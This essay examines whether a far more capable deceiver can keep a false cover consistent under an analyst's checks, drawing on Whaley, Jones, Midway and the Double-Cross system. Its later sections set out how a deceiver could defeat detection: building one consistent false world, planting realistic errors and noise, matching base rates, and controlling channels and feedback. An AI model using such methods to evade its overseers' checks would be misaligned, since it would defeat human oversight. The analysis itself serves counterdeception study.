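# Whether a far more capable deceiver can keep a cover fully consistent

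## What does incongruity theory say, and what does it assume about the deceiver?

Deception is the attempt to make another party believe something false. Armies, intelligence services, forgers and conjurors all practise it, and a small scholarly field, deception studies, compares their methods. Part of that field, called counterdeception, deals with how an intelligence officer can tell that an opponent has staged what the officer sees. William R. Harris coined the word in 1968 while brainstorming with the scholar Barton Whaley, according to a note in *Cyber Counterdeception*, a chapter from the MITRE Corporation, an American research organisation.

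Incongruity theory is the field's main explanation of why counterdeception can succeed. According to the theory, every deception leaves mismatches between the false story and the evidence, and someone who looks for them can find the deception. Whaley developed the theory's rules from military history and the tricks of stage magicians, and a research centre at CIA headquarters is named after him, as Porter writes in *Toward practical cyber counter deception*. R. V. Jones, a physicist who advised the Royal Air Force on scientific intelligence during the Second World War, supplied much of the practical advice.

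Whaley and Jones drew their lessons from people who deceived other people. The theory may apply differently when the deceiver knows far more, reasons better and works faster than the person trying to catch him (the *capability gap*). If mismatches come from shortages of time, labour and knowledge, a sufficiently able deceiver might leave none that anyone can find, but no amount of ability removes them if they follow from the nature of falsehood.

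### Hiding the real and showing the false

Suppose an air force keeps fifty fighters in a wood near its west coast and wants the enemy to believe they are near the east coast. Its men drape nets over the real aircraft, and in the east they mow a runway and set out fifty dummies made of wood and canvas. The air force is the *deceiver*. The enemy has an *analyst*, who must work out whether anyone is deceiving her. The *cover* is the false account (fifty fighters in the east) together with all the evidence the deceiver has arranged to support it. Evidence reaches the analyst through three *channels*: aerial photographs, intercepted radio traffic, and reports from an agent in the village beside the eastern runway.

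Whaley based his classification on the distinction between hiding something real, as the nets do, and showing something false, as the canvas aircraft do. Porter lists its six methods. A deceiver can hide the real by masking it (the nets), repackaging it (painting the fighters to look like trainers), or dazzling (creating so much confusion that the enemy cannot pick the fighters out). He can show the false by mimicking a real thing (the canvas aircraft), inventing another reality (a squadron that never existed, complete with a commander), or decoying (drawing attention elsewhere). Whaley ranked tricks that mask and mimic as the most likely to succeed, and those that dazzle and decoy as the least likely.

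A cover can be entirely true. The CIA's definition of deception includes true information that the deceiver has tailored before feeding it to the other side. If a real squadron leader actually visits the eastern field and dines in the village, both events are part of the cover.

### Whaley's rules and Jones's channels

Whaley started from the general rule that a real thing fits all of its characteristics and a false thing must fail to fit at least one. A working airfield has worn grass, oil stains, engine noise and mechanics in the pub, and nobody has to arrange any of it. A dummy airfield has only what its builders thought of and had time to make. Such a mismatch is an *incongruity*, a feature that is present but should be absent if the cover were true, or the reverse.

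Porter quotes a second rule and credits it jointly to Whaley and Jones: "Creating a deception simultaneously creates all the clues (incongruities) needed for its detection." Whaley added the corollary that there are always at least two incongruities, one about what the deceiver hides and one about what he shows in its place. The eastern airfield makes no noise, and in the west petrol lorries keep driving into an apparently empty wood and coming out lighter. An analyst who misses the silence may still notice the lorries.

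The American deception before the battle of Midway in June 1942 had flaws in both what it showed and what it hid. *Midway Revisited* (Stech and Elsässer, 2004) re-examines what the Japanese navy knew before the battle. The American Pacific Fleet used radio deception to make its aircraft carriers seem to be in the South-West Pacific while it prepared to ambush the Japanese near Midway. Radio intercepts put the carriers in the south, but nobody sighted one there after 17 May, and the south held no obvious objective for them. The Americans also extended reconnaissance from Midway from 500 miles to 700 and strengthened the island's defences, but did nothing similar in the Aleutians, which was odd if the fleet suspected nothing.

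Jones's "law of multiple sensors" holds that a fake is easier to expose when the analyst examines it through several channels at once. The law grew out of his interest in practical jokes, especially telephone hoaxes, in which the victim can judge only by a voice. *Some Lessons in Intelligence* (1995), the text of a talk at CIA headquarters, describes a contest in which one side opens as many channels as it can, while the other tries to block them or to send false and preferably consistent signals down them. Jones advised intelligence services to add channels and to make each one more detailed, so that a false signal must match the real one in more ways. For example, canvas dummy aircraft may pass as real in a photograph from high altitude, but a sharper photograph shows whether the grass has tyre marks, and an agent in the village can listen for engines.

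According to Jones's Lemma, a related maxim in writing on military deception, deception becomes harder as the number of channels open to the target grows, but within limits, the more of those channels the deceiver controls, the more likely the target is to believe him. People who cite Jones in the analyst's favour tend to omit the second half. If the deceiver has turned the agent in the village, the agent's reports strengthen the cover. The analyst needs an *independent channel*, one whose content the deceiver does not control.

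An episode from Jones's own war illustrates the second half. In late 1943 the American chiefs of staff suspected that the evidence for the V-1, the German flying bomb, might have been planted to draw British effort away from the Normandy landings. They sent the mathematician H. P. Robertson to go through Jones's material, and Jones recalled that Robertson accepted the case within an hour. Robertson was right, and the bombs began to fall on London the following June. But a German service able to plant matching false evidence in all of Jones's channels would presumably have convinced Robertson too.

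### An incongruity as a ratio of probabilities

A silent airfield is suspicious, though the squadron might merely be short of fuel. Stech and Elsässer offer a way to measure the suspicion. For a piece of evidence E, the analyst works out

p(E | cover true) / p(E | cover false)

The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting evidence E if the cover is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the cover is false. By Bayes's rule, the analyst multiplies her earlier odds that the cover is true by this ratio to get her new odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. An incongruity is evidence whose ratio falls well below 1.

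In their example, someone detects krypton gas in a Middle Eastern country and reasons that, since uranium enrichment gives off krypton, the country probably has a nuclear weapons programme. (The krypton that inspectors look for comes from reprocessing spent fuel, but the argument doesn't depend on that.) The reasoner has considered only the top of the ratio. Engineers also use krypton to test pipelines for leaks, so a country with many pipelines may give off the gas without enriching uranium.

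Suppose, using invented figures, that an analyst starts with a 10 per cent probability of enrichment, or odds of 1 to 9, and that enrichment would produce detectable krypton 90 per cent of the time. If krypton turns up without enrichment only 1 per cent of the time, the ratio of the two probabilities is 90, and detecting krypton raises the probability of enrichment to about 91 per cent. If pipelines raise that 1 per cent to 60 per cent, the ratio is 1.5 and the probability rises to only about 14 per cent. Stech and Elsässer add that a government might release krypton on purpose, as a cheap way to deter its neighbours. The more likely that is, the weaker krypton is as evidence of enrichment.

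The same arithmetic works for the dummy airfield, again with invented figures for a week of observation.

| What the analyst gets | If the airfield is real | If it is a dummy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs show fifty aircraft | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| No radio traffic from the control tower | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1/3 |
| The agent hears no engines | 0.02 | 0.8 | 1/40 |

If the three results are independent under each account, their ratios multiply to 1/120. An analyst who began at 4 to 1 in favour of a real airfield ends at 1 to 30, a probability of about 3 per cent. The photographs do not change her odds, although they look like her best evidence.

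The deceiver must therefore bring every ratio to 1 by removing what a false cover would otherwise reveal and supplying what a true one would produce. An analyst who sees only ratios of 1 and reasons correctly ends up no more or less confident that the airfield is real than when she started. If she becomes more confident, she has made the krypton mistake of ignoring the ratio's denominator.

Stech and Elsässer built software that ranks possible observations by this ratio for a given situation. The output separates events that a deceiver must hide, events worth faking, and events that carry no information either way. It often includes events whose absence is informative. They point out that a deception planner can use the list as readily as an analyst can. The method is more useful to whichever side estimates the probabilities better.

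Likelihood ratios also explain why a clean record is less reassuring than it seems. *Framing Deceptive Dynamics in Terms of Abductive Cognition* (Fanti Rovetta, 2020) quotes Richards Heuer of the CIA, who warned analysts not to reject deception merely because they saw no sign of it, since a well-planned deception should leave no signs that are easy to find. Suppose an analyst looks for a month and finds no flaw. She learns a lot if the deceiver she suspects is clumsy, because that result would then be improbable unless the cover were true, but she learns almost nothing if the deceiver is very able, because the result is nearly as probable when the cover is false.

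### Two readings of the theory

Whaley's rules can rest on either of two foundations.

On the *necessity reading*, a false thing differs from the real one because it is a different thing. The wood-and-canvas airfield cannot launch fifty fighters. If the deceiver improved it until it could, it would be a real airfield and the cover would be true. This holds however large the capability gap is. But the reading is close to a truism, since it guarantees a difference somewhere but not one that affects a photograph, a radio signal or what a villager hears.

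On the *limited-means reading*, incongruities reach the analyst because deceivers run out of time, labour, knowledge or control. An air force building a decoy, for example, may forget the tyre marks or have no lorry to spare for making them. This is a claim about past deceivers. It could well be true of all of them and still fail for a deceiver with more of these resources.

Whaley's wording favours the necessity reading, in which every deception must have a flaw. His rules are that a false thing *must* lack some characteristic of the real one and that making a deception creates clues to it. Neither rule mentions the deceiver's resources. In a passage from *Practise to Deceive* that Fanti Rovetta reproduces, Whaley calls the incongruent characteristics "ever-present". But he makes a large concession in the same passage by describing a successful deception as one in which none of them is accessible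 to the target's sensors.

With Jeffrey Busby, Whaley went further and claimed that deception can always be detected in theory, and often in practice. The theoretical claim is defensible if it means that some conceivable sensor would pick up the difference, which is the necessity reading again, but it does not follow that the target's sensors would. Whaley and Busby's evidence was a comparison of forty-six kinds of detective, nearly all of whom used the same general procedures. This is good evidence about how people catch the deceptions they catch, but poor evidence that deception can always be detected, because a deception that nobody detected leaves no case to study.

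Jones's advice, by contrast, is about a fallible opponent with a great deal to do. In his talk, he recommended many channels in the hope that the opponent "may fail" to block some of them, and searching channels because the opponent may fail to match a genuine signal. Jones did not state an assumption about limited resources, but his advice clearly relies on one, since a deceiver who never failed to block or match anything would defeat it. He also opened by warning his audience to draw on his experience with caution, because the scale of their work was so different from his own.

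Porter states the assumption outright in order to attack it. He argues that counterdeception developed in a physical world where resources are scarce, and that its methods rest on the assumption that a deceiver will either leave contrary evidence behind or simulate reality incompletely. He considers resources in cyberspace "effectively limitless", so training that serves an analyst well elsewhere may mislead her there. Grant and Henderson (2025), who review theories of deception for use in cyber operations, also presume that existing theories were designed for physical domains, though their review leaves out counterdeception.

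Porter's criticism applies to the limited-means reading but not to the necessity reading, and even against the limited-means reading it proves less than he claims. His remedy is for analysts to ask how large and well organised a group would have to be to run a given operation, which is a question about limits on labour. He also notes that web traffic and e-mail need a two-way connection, however the attacker disguises their purpose. Running a convincing organisation evidently still takes resources, even though copying a file in cyberspace takes almost none.

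Stech and Elsässer's method requires neither reading. They compare how probable each observation is with and without deception, and the ratio of the two probabilities can be 1 for some observations and far from 1 for others.

Fanti Rovetta gives the best reason to doubt that the necessity reading protects anyone. He borrows a distinction from the logician John Woods between the consequences a hypothesis has and the consequences a reasoner draws. "There is a fighter squadron in the east" has endless consequences, including for the price of eggs in the village and the wear on a particular gate hinge. No deceiver could work through them all, but neither could any analyst, and the deceiver has to match only those the analyst will draw and then verify. Fanti Rovetta thinks forecasting these can be extremely daunting, and for a human staff officer it surely is. But it is still a far smaller task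 than making a false thing true in every respect, and a better-informed and faster mind would presumably do better at it.

### Whether a flaw exists, whether a check would expose it, whether anyone would notice

Much confusion about the theory comes from running together three separate claims.

- **An incongruity exists.** Somewhere in the world there is a difference between how things are and how they would be if the cover were true. The necessity reading supports this claim and no other.
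- **An available check would expose it.** A *check* is any observation, question or test that the analyst uses to compare the cover with what she would expect if it were true. The difference has to change the result of a check that she is able to make.
- **The analyst would recognise it.** She has to notice the odd result and see that it points to deception.

If the analyst of the dummy airfield has only high-altitude photographs, the missing engines are still an incongruity, but none of her checks can expose it, however skilled she is.

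The failure at Midway came at a later point, after the Japanese navy had received reports that contained the oddities. Stech and Elsässer put the evidence into a probability model. It began with a 70 per cent chance of the course Japanese planners favoured, in which the Americans would be surprised and then respond to the invasion, and a 9 per cent chance of an ambush. The evidence available by 3 June raised the chance of an ambush to 98 per cent. Stech and Elsässer chose the probabilities sixty years later, knowing how the battle ended, so the 98 per cent is weak evidence of what a Japanese officer should have believed. It does show that the failure did not come from a lack of evidence. They list several common failures at this stage: analysts miss the anomaly, dismiss it as irrelevant, blame it on a gap in collection or an error in processing, or notice it but never think of deception.

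At Midway, the Americans had pieced together about 90 per cent of the Japanese plan by breaking codes, so they knew a great deal about the target of their deception. The deception still left incongruities, but it worked.

Porter's strongest evidence is hard to interpret without these distinctions. Whaley expected that computers, being good at spotting incongruities, would alert analysts to suspicious patterns. Porter observes that software that flags anomalies on computer networks is now widespread, yet deception in cyberspace still flourishes. The deceptions may produce no anomalies that the software can detect, or the software may detect them but nobody picks them out from the rest. Only the first possibility would count against the view that available checks expose deceivers. According to *Cyber Counterdeception*, Whaley and Jones disagree with more pessimistic writers over who holds the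 advantage, and that disagreement often has the same ambiguity.

The idea of a perfect cover belongs with the second claim. A *fully consistent cover* is one for which no check available to the analyst gives results that differ from those the truth of the cover would give. In symbols, for every available check and every possible result r,

p(r | cover true) = p(r | cover false)

The equality has to hold for results taken together as well as one at a time. Each photograph of the eastern field might look right on its own, while thirty in a row show each aircraft parked in exactly the same spot every time. According to Stech and Elsässer, Jones recommended checking for this kind of pattern, since fake data can have a normal average and still not vary the way genuine data do. Small discrepancies also add up. If each day's evidence has a ratio of 0.99 and the days are independent, the combined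 ratio after a year is about 1/39.

Full consistency is a demanding standard, and a deceiver can succeed without meeting it. The analyst may not make every check available to her, or she may notice flaws in the cover and explain them away. The standard also depends on what the analyst is able to check. A canvas decoy aircraft may be fully consistent for an enemy with only one camera, but no longer so once he recruits someone in a nearby village.

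## Which flaws in a cover would greater capability remove?

If covers have flaws because deceivers are short of time, labour, knowledge or control, a more capable deceiver should leave fewer flaws. But greater capability makes up for some of these shortages better than others. For example, if an air force is building a dummy airfield, better staff would know what a real one looks like and might save some of the carpentry, but they could not make fifty canvas aircraft fly.

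Heuer (1981), in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, applied experimental psychology to military deception and judged that the deceiver has a clear advantage even with these handicaps. How much larger that advantage would be for a more capable deceiver depends on where the deceiver's flaws come from.

### Five sources of incongruity

A cover can go wrong in five main ways. The deceiver may not know what the real thing looks like. He may lack the labour to copy it. He or his helpers may forget what they said, or contradict each other. Somebody else may already hold evidence of the truth. Or the real thing would do something the false one can't.

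Ignorance is the easiest of these flaws to imagine removing. A staff officer who has never serviced an aircraft won't think of the oil that drips from parked engines and kills patches of grass, but a deceiver who has read every maintenance manual and studied a thousand photographs will. He can also work out things nobody has told him, such as how many lorries a day must use the lane to supply fifty fighters with petrol, and that they will churn up the verge at the bend. But without information to start from, he can't work out what the villagers call the lane if they don't use the name on the map. Greater capability should therefore reduce ignorance of general matters much faster than ignorance of local ones.

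Labour divides in a similar way, into writing and physical work. Much of a deception is writing: orders, signals, and letters home from fifty invented pilots, each with his own family and complaints. A much faster mind could write all of it very quickly, but someone would still have to mow the runway. A clever planner can reduce the mowing by skipping the parts that no camera sees, but can't eliminate it. Porter's view that resources in cyberspace are effectively limitless is most plausible where the whole cover consists of text.

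Liars also have to remember what they have said. Adams-Quackenbush (2015), in *The Effects of Cognitive Load and Lying Types on Deception Cues*, starts from evidence that lying is mentally demanding, which is why some researchers have proposed catching liars by adding to the demand. An interviewer might ask a suspect to recount the day in reverse order. A deceiver with memory to spare can do this as easily as recounting it forwards, so the check becomes less effective as the capability gap grows. Coordination errors are harder to remove if the deceiver works through other people. A planner who never forgets anything but employs forty soldiers to light the runway lamps still depends on the soldiers' ordinary memories.

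Traces in other people's hands are a different problem. Suppose a holidaymaker photographed the eastern field last month, when there were cows on it, and the print is in an album a hundred miles away. If the deceiver knows about the print, he can choose a cover that fits it, such as a squadron that arrived last week, after the photograph was taken. A better reasoner would be good at choosing such a cover. If the deceiver doesn't know about the print, he can only guess what photographs are likely to exist and avoid a story they would contradict. To remove the print itself, he would have to reach the album, and a burglary would leave new traces.

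Real effects are even harder to fake, because producing them usually requires having the real thing. Before Midway, American radio operators could imitate the signals of aircraft carriers in the south but not the aircraft. Stech and Elsässer suggest that the Japanese might have exposed the trick in late May with a realistic feint towards New Guinea or Australia. This follows Jones's advice to stage "experiments" that force an opponent to reveal more than he otherwise would. The Americans had already run one, in which Midway's garrison announced in an uncoded signal that the island was short of water and Japanese listeners reported that "AF" was short of water. This confirmed that AF, the main target in the Japanese plans, was Midway.

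A feint could have provided useful evidence without settling whether the carriers were in the south. Suppose, using invented figures, that carriers in the south would have attacked the feint 70 per cent of the time and otherwise stayed hidden. If no attack came, the likelihood ratio would be 0.3, so the odds that the carriers were in the south would fall to less than a third of their previous value. If carrier aircraft did attack, the carriers were there, since false radio traffic could not produce aircraft.

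A deceiver who can't produce an effect will offer an excuse. If enemy bombers cross the east coast and no fighters rise to meet them, he lets it be known that the squadron is out of fuel. But if a real squadron is out of fuel one day in twenty, an empty sky is still only about 1/20 as likely with a real squadron as with a fake one. He can do better by staging the shortage in advance, with idle lorries and complaints on the radio, so that the cover predicts an empty sky. But then the enemy believes that the fifty fighters can't fly and has no reason to hold back his own aircraft to guard against them, which was the purpose of the cover.

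Greater capability directly reduces ignorance, the labour of composing a cover and lapses of memory, while traces and effects depend on what the deceiver can reach. This division is not strict, because a capable deceiver can find ways to extend his reach. He might persuade the holidaymaker to hand over the print, or borrow real fighters for an afternoon, and some wartime services took over an enemy's agents. But each of these requires acting in the world, which takes time and depends on other people, and somebody may notice.

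### The cost of keeping a story straight

A liar who talks for long enough seems bound to contradict himself, because the number of possible contradictions grows much faster than the number of statements. Fifty statements form 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs, and a contradiction in any one of them could give him away. Five hundred statements form 124,750 pairs, about a hundred times as many. Checking every pair is not enough either. "The squadron has fifty aircraft", "forty were flying at noon" and "twenty were on the ground at noon" are compatible two at a time but not all together, and five hundred statements contain more than 20 million groups of three.

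The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the deceiver makes up each answer separately and then compares it with all the others. A better method is to settle on one false world before anyone asks, including how many aircraft there are, who flies them and who was in the air at noon, and then look up each answer in it. Statements that are all true of a single possible world can't contradict one another, however many there are, so he doesn't need to compare them. Logicians rely on the same fact when they prove a set of axioms consistent by describing one structure in which every axiom holds.

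The effort he needs now depends on how detailed the false world has to be. Suppose the squadron needs 2,000 recorded facts, and that recording a fact, looking one up, and comparing two statements each take one unit of effort.

| Statements the deceiver must make | Comparing every pair | Building one model and looking up answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,225 | 2,050 |
| 65 | 2,080 | 2,065 |
| 500 | 124,750 | 2,500 |

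For a short interview, the deceiver may as well improvise. From about 65 statements on, the model takes less work than improvising, and by 500 it takes far less.

The figure of 2,000 makes the deceiver's task look too easy in one way, because an analyst may ask about something the model leaves open, such as the cook's name. The deceiver must then add a fact, make sure it fits the rest, and stick to it. But the figure also makes the task look too hard, because a model can contain rules as well as facts. If it records how many gallons a fighter burns an hour and who flew for how long, he can work out thousands of answers about petrol that nobody has written down. A deceiver who reasons well needs fewer recorded facts for the same number of answers.

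A cover must be consistent with everything true that the analyst might know, as well as with itself. A novelist can keep a large cast in order and still put a full moon on a night when there was none, and the analyst may have a lunar calendar or a holidaymaker's photograph that shows the error. The easiest way for the deceiver to avoid such errors is to start from the real world and change as little as possible. Every question about the unchanged part then has a true answer, which automatically agrees with every independent source, including strangers' photographs.

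Before the Battle of Midway, Japanese reconnaissance aircraft identified the carriers *Hornet* and *Enterprise* near the Solomon Islands on 15 and 16 May. The American radio deception had only to make it seem that the carriers had stayed in the area. It did not have to change anything the Japanese had learned about their earlier movements.

The number of altered facts is only a rough guide to how much work a cover takes, because some facts have far more consequences than others. A deceiver who claims that a squadron moved on Thursday, when it moved on Tuesday, must falsify two days of petrol deliveries. If the squadron never existed, he must supply its payroll, its post, its football team and the memories of everyone who ought to have trained with it. He has to fake only the consequences that someone might observe. But he can't always choose a small lie, because how much has to be false depends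 on the purpose of the deception. A commander who needs the enemy to fear fifty fighters in the east gains little from inventing two, even if that lie is very safe.

### What happens when lying becomes cheap

Game theory offers a way to study the effect of cost on deception. Zhang and Zhu (2018), in *A Game-Theoretic Foundation of Deception*, describe a game with one deceiver and one person he hopes to mislead, here the analyst. The truth is a number θ between 0 and 1, which could stand for the share of the fighters that are in the east. The deceiver knows θ and sends a report r. The analyst sees the report and chooses an estimate a. Each of them tries to keep a cost low:

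analyst's cost = (a − θ)²

deceiver's cost = (a − θ − b)² + k(r − θ)²

The analyst wants her estimate to be right, while the deceiver wants it to be too high by b. The parameter k sets how heavily he is penalized for misreporting. The penalty grows with the square of the lie, so a lie twice as large carries four times the penalty.

The analyst knows b and k, so she expects exaggeration and corrects for it. Over part of the scale, the deceiver sends a different inflated report for each true value, so she can work out the exact truth from the report. He bears the penalty for lying without misleading her, but he can't simply stop, because she would correct an honest report downwards and estimate a value below the truth.

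This pattern has to break down near the top of the scale, since no report can exceed 1. Above some point the deceiver runs out of higher numbers, reports 1 for a whole range of true values, and leaves the analyst knowing only the range. Zhang and Zhu call the part of the scale where she recovers the exact truth the undeceivable region. When θ is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, that region can reach no higher than

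1 − (b/k)(1 − e^(−k/b))

With b at 1/8, the formula gives a limit of 0.875 if k is 1, about 0.31 if k is 0.1, and 0.06 if k is 1/64. In the equilibrium that Zhang and Zhu work out for k = 1/64, the region has disappeared, and the deceiver reports 1 whatever the truth is.

Even then he tells her something. He words the report one way when θ is below 1/4 and another way when it is above. The analyst responds with estimates of 1/8 and 5/8, the midpoints of the two ranges. When θ is exactly 1/4, he would like her to estimate 3/8, which is equally far from her two estimates, so he has no reason to move the boundary. He gives this much away because he wants her to be wrong by only a modest amount, and an estimate that was far too high would hurt him too.

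If greater capability makes lying easier, it lowers k, and the analyst learns less from what the deceiver tells her. But an analyst in the "deceivable" part of the scale doesn't believe anything false. She knows that the report is worthless beyond a certain point, so she picks the middle of the range. In this game, she would form a false belief only if she underestimated how easy lying had become. Zhang and Zhu also add a test that indicates which half of the range the truth lies in and is right 90 per cent of the time. The deceiver cannot tamper with the test, and it lowers the analyst's expected loss from about 0.04 to 0.02.

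The game has a single report, so it doesn't model the task of keeping five hundred statements consistent. Zhang and Zhu also count legal penalties among the costs of deception, along with effort and resources, and greater capability reduces penalties less than it reduces effort. The result is therefore better evidence about how a low cost of deception affects trust than about whether a capable deceiver can build a good cover.

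### Evidence that is too neat

A deceiver who gets the averages right can still give himself away by making his data too regular. Suppose lorries reach a real airfield at eight o'clock on average. Most come a few minutes early, and now and then one breaks down and arrives at eleven. A clerk who invents the log for a dummy airfield writes 7.55, 8.05, 8.00 and 7.58. His average is right, but the variance (how widely the times scatter) is too small, and the log lacks the skew (how lopsided the scatter is) that an occasional very late lorry would produce. Jones's test for fake data, as Stech and Elsässer describe it, checks both variance and skew against base-rate data, meaning records of how genuine cases behave.

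People are bad at making up random data. Someone asked to invent 200 coin tosses will probably avoid long runs, although a real series has about a 97 per cent chance of containing six heads or six tails in a row. Nothing suggests that a more capable deceiver would share this fault. Instead of inventing the times, it could draw them at random from the right distribution, including breakdowns, which would give them realistic variance and skew.

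Channels can also agree too closely. Stech and Elsässer distinguish *local* deception, which affects one observation, from *global* deception, which an adversary coordinates. An agent who makes up stories to raise his pay is a local problem, and so is a broken camera. Such problems are unlikely to follow a common pattern over time and across sensors, whereas an adversary's false evidence should be highly consistent. The consistency he needs is therefore a sign to look for.

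Suppose the analyst has three channels, each of which gets the day's events right 90 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three will be right on about 73 per cent of days, and the chance that they are all right for thirty days running is about 1 in 13,000. If a deceiver controls the three channels and carefully makes them agree perfectly for a month, that agreement is evidence against his cover, with a likelihood ratio of about 1/13,000.

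The deceiver should plant mistakes. The agent should miscount now and then, and an intercepted message should occasionally give the wrong day. Camera and agent reports on a real airfield contain some contradictions, and a good cover contains about as many.

To get the number right, the deceiver must know the distribution of each feature he fakes and how the features vary together, because much natural irregularity has shared causes. One storm delays lorries, grounds fighters and causes radio static, so he has to put a storm that actually happened into his model once and work out its effects on every channel. He also needs to know how often the analyst's instruments and agents are wrong, which is best recorded in her files.

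Reasoning helps a deceiver get the links between features right, but it helps much less with how often each one occurs. Suppose that deliveries to real airfields come late on 30 per cent of days. A deceiver who has watched one airfield for a hundred days will typically misjudge that figure by four or five percentage points. A more capable deceiver can't get a more exact frequency from the same hundred days, though with a good theory of how lorries run he might need fewer days. If he settles on 25 per cent, he is fairly safe on that single feature, because an analyst who knows the true figure would need about two years of daily records before the evidence against him reached 100 to 1. An analyst who followed fifty independent features, each wrong by as much, would reach the same odds in about a fortnight.

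This is a strong argument for Jones's advice to make each channel more detailed, but it depends on the analyst knowing the base rates better than the deceiver does. If the deceiver has studied four hundred airfields and the analyst has studied three, her idea of natural disorder will be less accurate than his, and she may well mistake his forgery for a real airfield and a real airfield for a forgery.

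### The demon and the simulator

René Descartes, in his *Meditations* (1641), imagined a deceiver with none of these difficulties, a demon of the utmost power and cunning. The sky, the earth and Descartes's own hands might all be illusions of the demon's making. Descartes could still be certain that he existed, because he had to exist in order to be wrong. But that certainty gave him no way to find out whether his hands were real.

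The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2001) offers a modern counterpart in *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* He argues that at least one of three things is true: almost every civilisation at our stage dies out before it gains immense computing power, almost none of those that gain it run many simulations of their ancestors, or we are almost certainly living in such a simulation. The argument requires that simulated people can't tell their experiences from real ones, so Bostrom has to explain how the simulator would keep up the illusion.

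Bostrom's simulator leaves out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior and heavily compresses distant stars. It tracks what every person believes, and when someone is about to look through an electron microscope, it fills in what she will see. Bostrom estimates that simulating the whole of human history would take roughly 10³² to 10³⁵ operations. A computer with the mass of a large planet might perform 10⁴² operations a second and could finish in less than a ten-millionth of a second. Most of the computation would go into simulating brains, and comparatively little into simulating their surroundings.

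Computers inside the simulation are an exception to this shortcut. A working computer turns tiny physical events that nobody watches into results that people can check independently, so the simulator may have to represent each machine continuously, down to its individual logic elements. As with the canvas fighters, the difficulty is that a fake computer that always gives the right answers has to do the computing. Bostrom's simulator can do this because it has so much more computing power than we do.

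Bostrom also allows for mistakes. If one occurred, he writes, the director could "edit the states of any brains that have become aware of an anomaly", or go back a few seconds and run the scene again. Running the scene again changes the result of the check, so the flaw never reaches the observer. Editing her brain leaves the result as it was but stops her from knowing about it. Neither remedy requires the director to have foreseen the error. Even in this extreme case, Bostrom assumes a deceiver who can repair anything afterwards, not one who gets everything right the first time.

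A simulator's power removes the flaws that cleverness alone leaves in a cover. The simulator can alter any album, because the album is part of the simulation, and it can produce any effect, because it decides what follows from what. No channel of evidence is independent of it. In *On whether we're living in a simulation*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson responds to the question of whether he lives in a simulation by asking whether he could hope to learn more about it by examining facts. If he couldn't, every likelihood ratio is 1, because whoever described the scenario stipulated it.

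These cases show that a cover could, without contradiction, pass every check its victim can make, so any argument that deception must always be detectable by its target is mistaken. They don't show that intelligence is enough to achieve such a cover, because the demon and the simulator also have complete control of the victim's world, and their success depends mostly on that control. A rather dim demon who could erase each doubt as it arose would never need a clever lie. If Descartes's demon kept all his cunning but had only the powers of an innkeeper in the village beside the eastern airfield, he could tell the analyst's agent a story without a slip, but the cows would still be in the photograph.

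## What happens when the deceiver controls what the analyst sees?

No human deceiver has controlled everything his victim sees, but in 1944 the British came close on one subject, where the Allied armies in southern England were. Germany could look for those armies with spies, aircraft and radio receivers. British officers ran the spies, Allied fighters kept most of the aircraft away, and Allied signallers sent false traffic for the receivers to pick up.

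### Double-Cross and the decrypts

Germany sent spies to Britain, where MI5, the British security service, caught them and persuaded the useful ones to change sides. They kept reporting to their German controllers, but MI5 now decided what they reported. The Twenty Committee oversaw the operation, which became known as Double-Cross because twenty in Roman numerals is XX. In *Deception* (1989), the journalist Edward Jay Epstein quotes the committee's chairman, John Masterman, who wrote that the British "actively ran and controlled the German espionage system in this country".

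MI5 needed the Germans to value the agents' reports, so it let the agents send true information that was harmless or arrived slightly too late to use. Some agents also claimed to have helpers who didn't exist. Juan Pujol, a Spaniard the British called Garbo, eventually reported on behalf of more than twenty invented informants.

A deceiver also wants *feedback* on what the analyst believes or suspects. The double agents supplied some of it, because their controllers' questions showed what the Germans didn't know and what worried them. More came from British codebreakers, who could read the radio messages that the Abwehr, German military intelligence, sent between its headquarters and its outstations. MI5 could therefore pass a false report to the Madrid outstation and then read what Madrid told Berlin about it. German intelligence had nothing comparable. *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on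 Military Deception* (Daniel, Herbig and colleagues, 1980) reports that Colonel John Bevan, who co-ordinated British deception, gave the decrypts full credit for keeping his more complicated stories going.

The system's greatest test was the invasion of France. The Allies meant to land in Normandy, and a plan called Fortitude South was supposed to persuade the Germans that a larger landing would follow at the Pas-de-Calais, where the Channel is narrowest. The deceivers invented an army group in south-east England under General George Patton to carry it out. They built dummy landing craft and sent false radio traffic, and the double agents reported on the group's units and movements. (Epstein puts Patton's phantom army in the north of England, which would have been an odd place from which to threaten Calais, so his account needs care on details.)

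Controlling the agents had not been enough in 1943. That summer the Allies pretended they were about to invade France, hoping to provoke air battles and keep German troops in the west. German intelligence had concluded that Britain lacked the forces to invade that summer, and the response was disappointing. So in 1944 the planners first made the threat look physically possible. They had 35 to 40 divisions for a Channel crossing, and they built up an imaginary force twice that size.

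Three days after the Normandy landings, Garbo sent his German controllers a long message arguing that Normandy was a diversion. The Allied planners had expected their story to collapse once the Germans saw the size of the real invasion. When they found that the Germans still believed it, they kept it going. Strong German forces waited near Calais for about six weeks after the landings.

### Why the mistakes did not expose it

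Pujol's cover had plenty of flaws. Before the British recruited him, he wrote his reports "from Britain" in Lisbon and told the Germans that men in Glasgow would do anything for a litre of wine. Later, one of his imaginary informants was supposed to live in Liverpool, where he would almost certainly have seen the ships gathering for the invasion of North Africa in 1942. So MI5 invented a fatal illness for him and put a notice of his death in a local newspaper.

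The deception was in more danger a few weeks before the Normandy landings, when German officers in Lisbon kidnapped Johann Jebsen, an Abwehr man who secretly helped the British and knew that one of their best agents was a double. MI5 could do little except watch the decrypts for a sign that he had talked, and it found none. After the landings, divisions that supposedly belonged to Patton began to turn up in Normandy. The deceivers explained that these divisions had been sent as reinforcements, and invented new ones to replace them.

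MI5 repaired the flaws it could foresee, was lucky with Jebsen, and left the Germans to excuse the mistake about wine. Daniel and Herbig report that the British officers running the agents thought the Germans forgave egregious errors rather than consider that an agent had changed sides. German spymasters' pay depended on how well their agents performed, so the people best placed to notice a mistake had a financial reason to overlook it. They also had few other sources, which made the agents they had look better.

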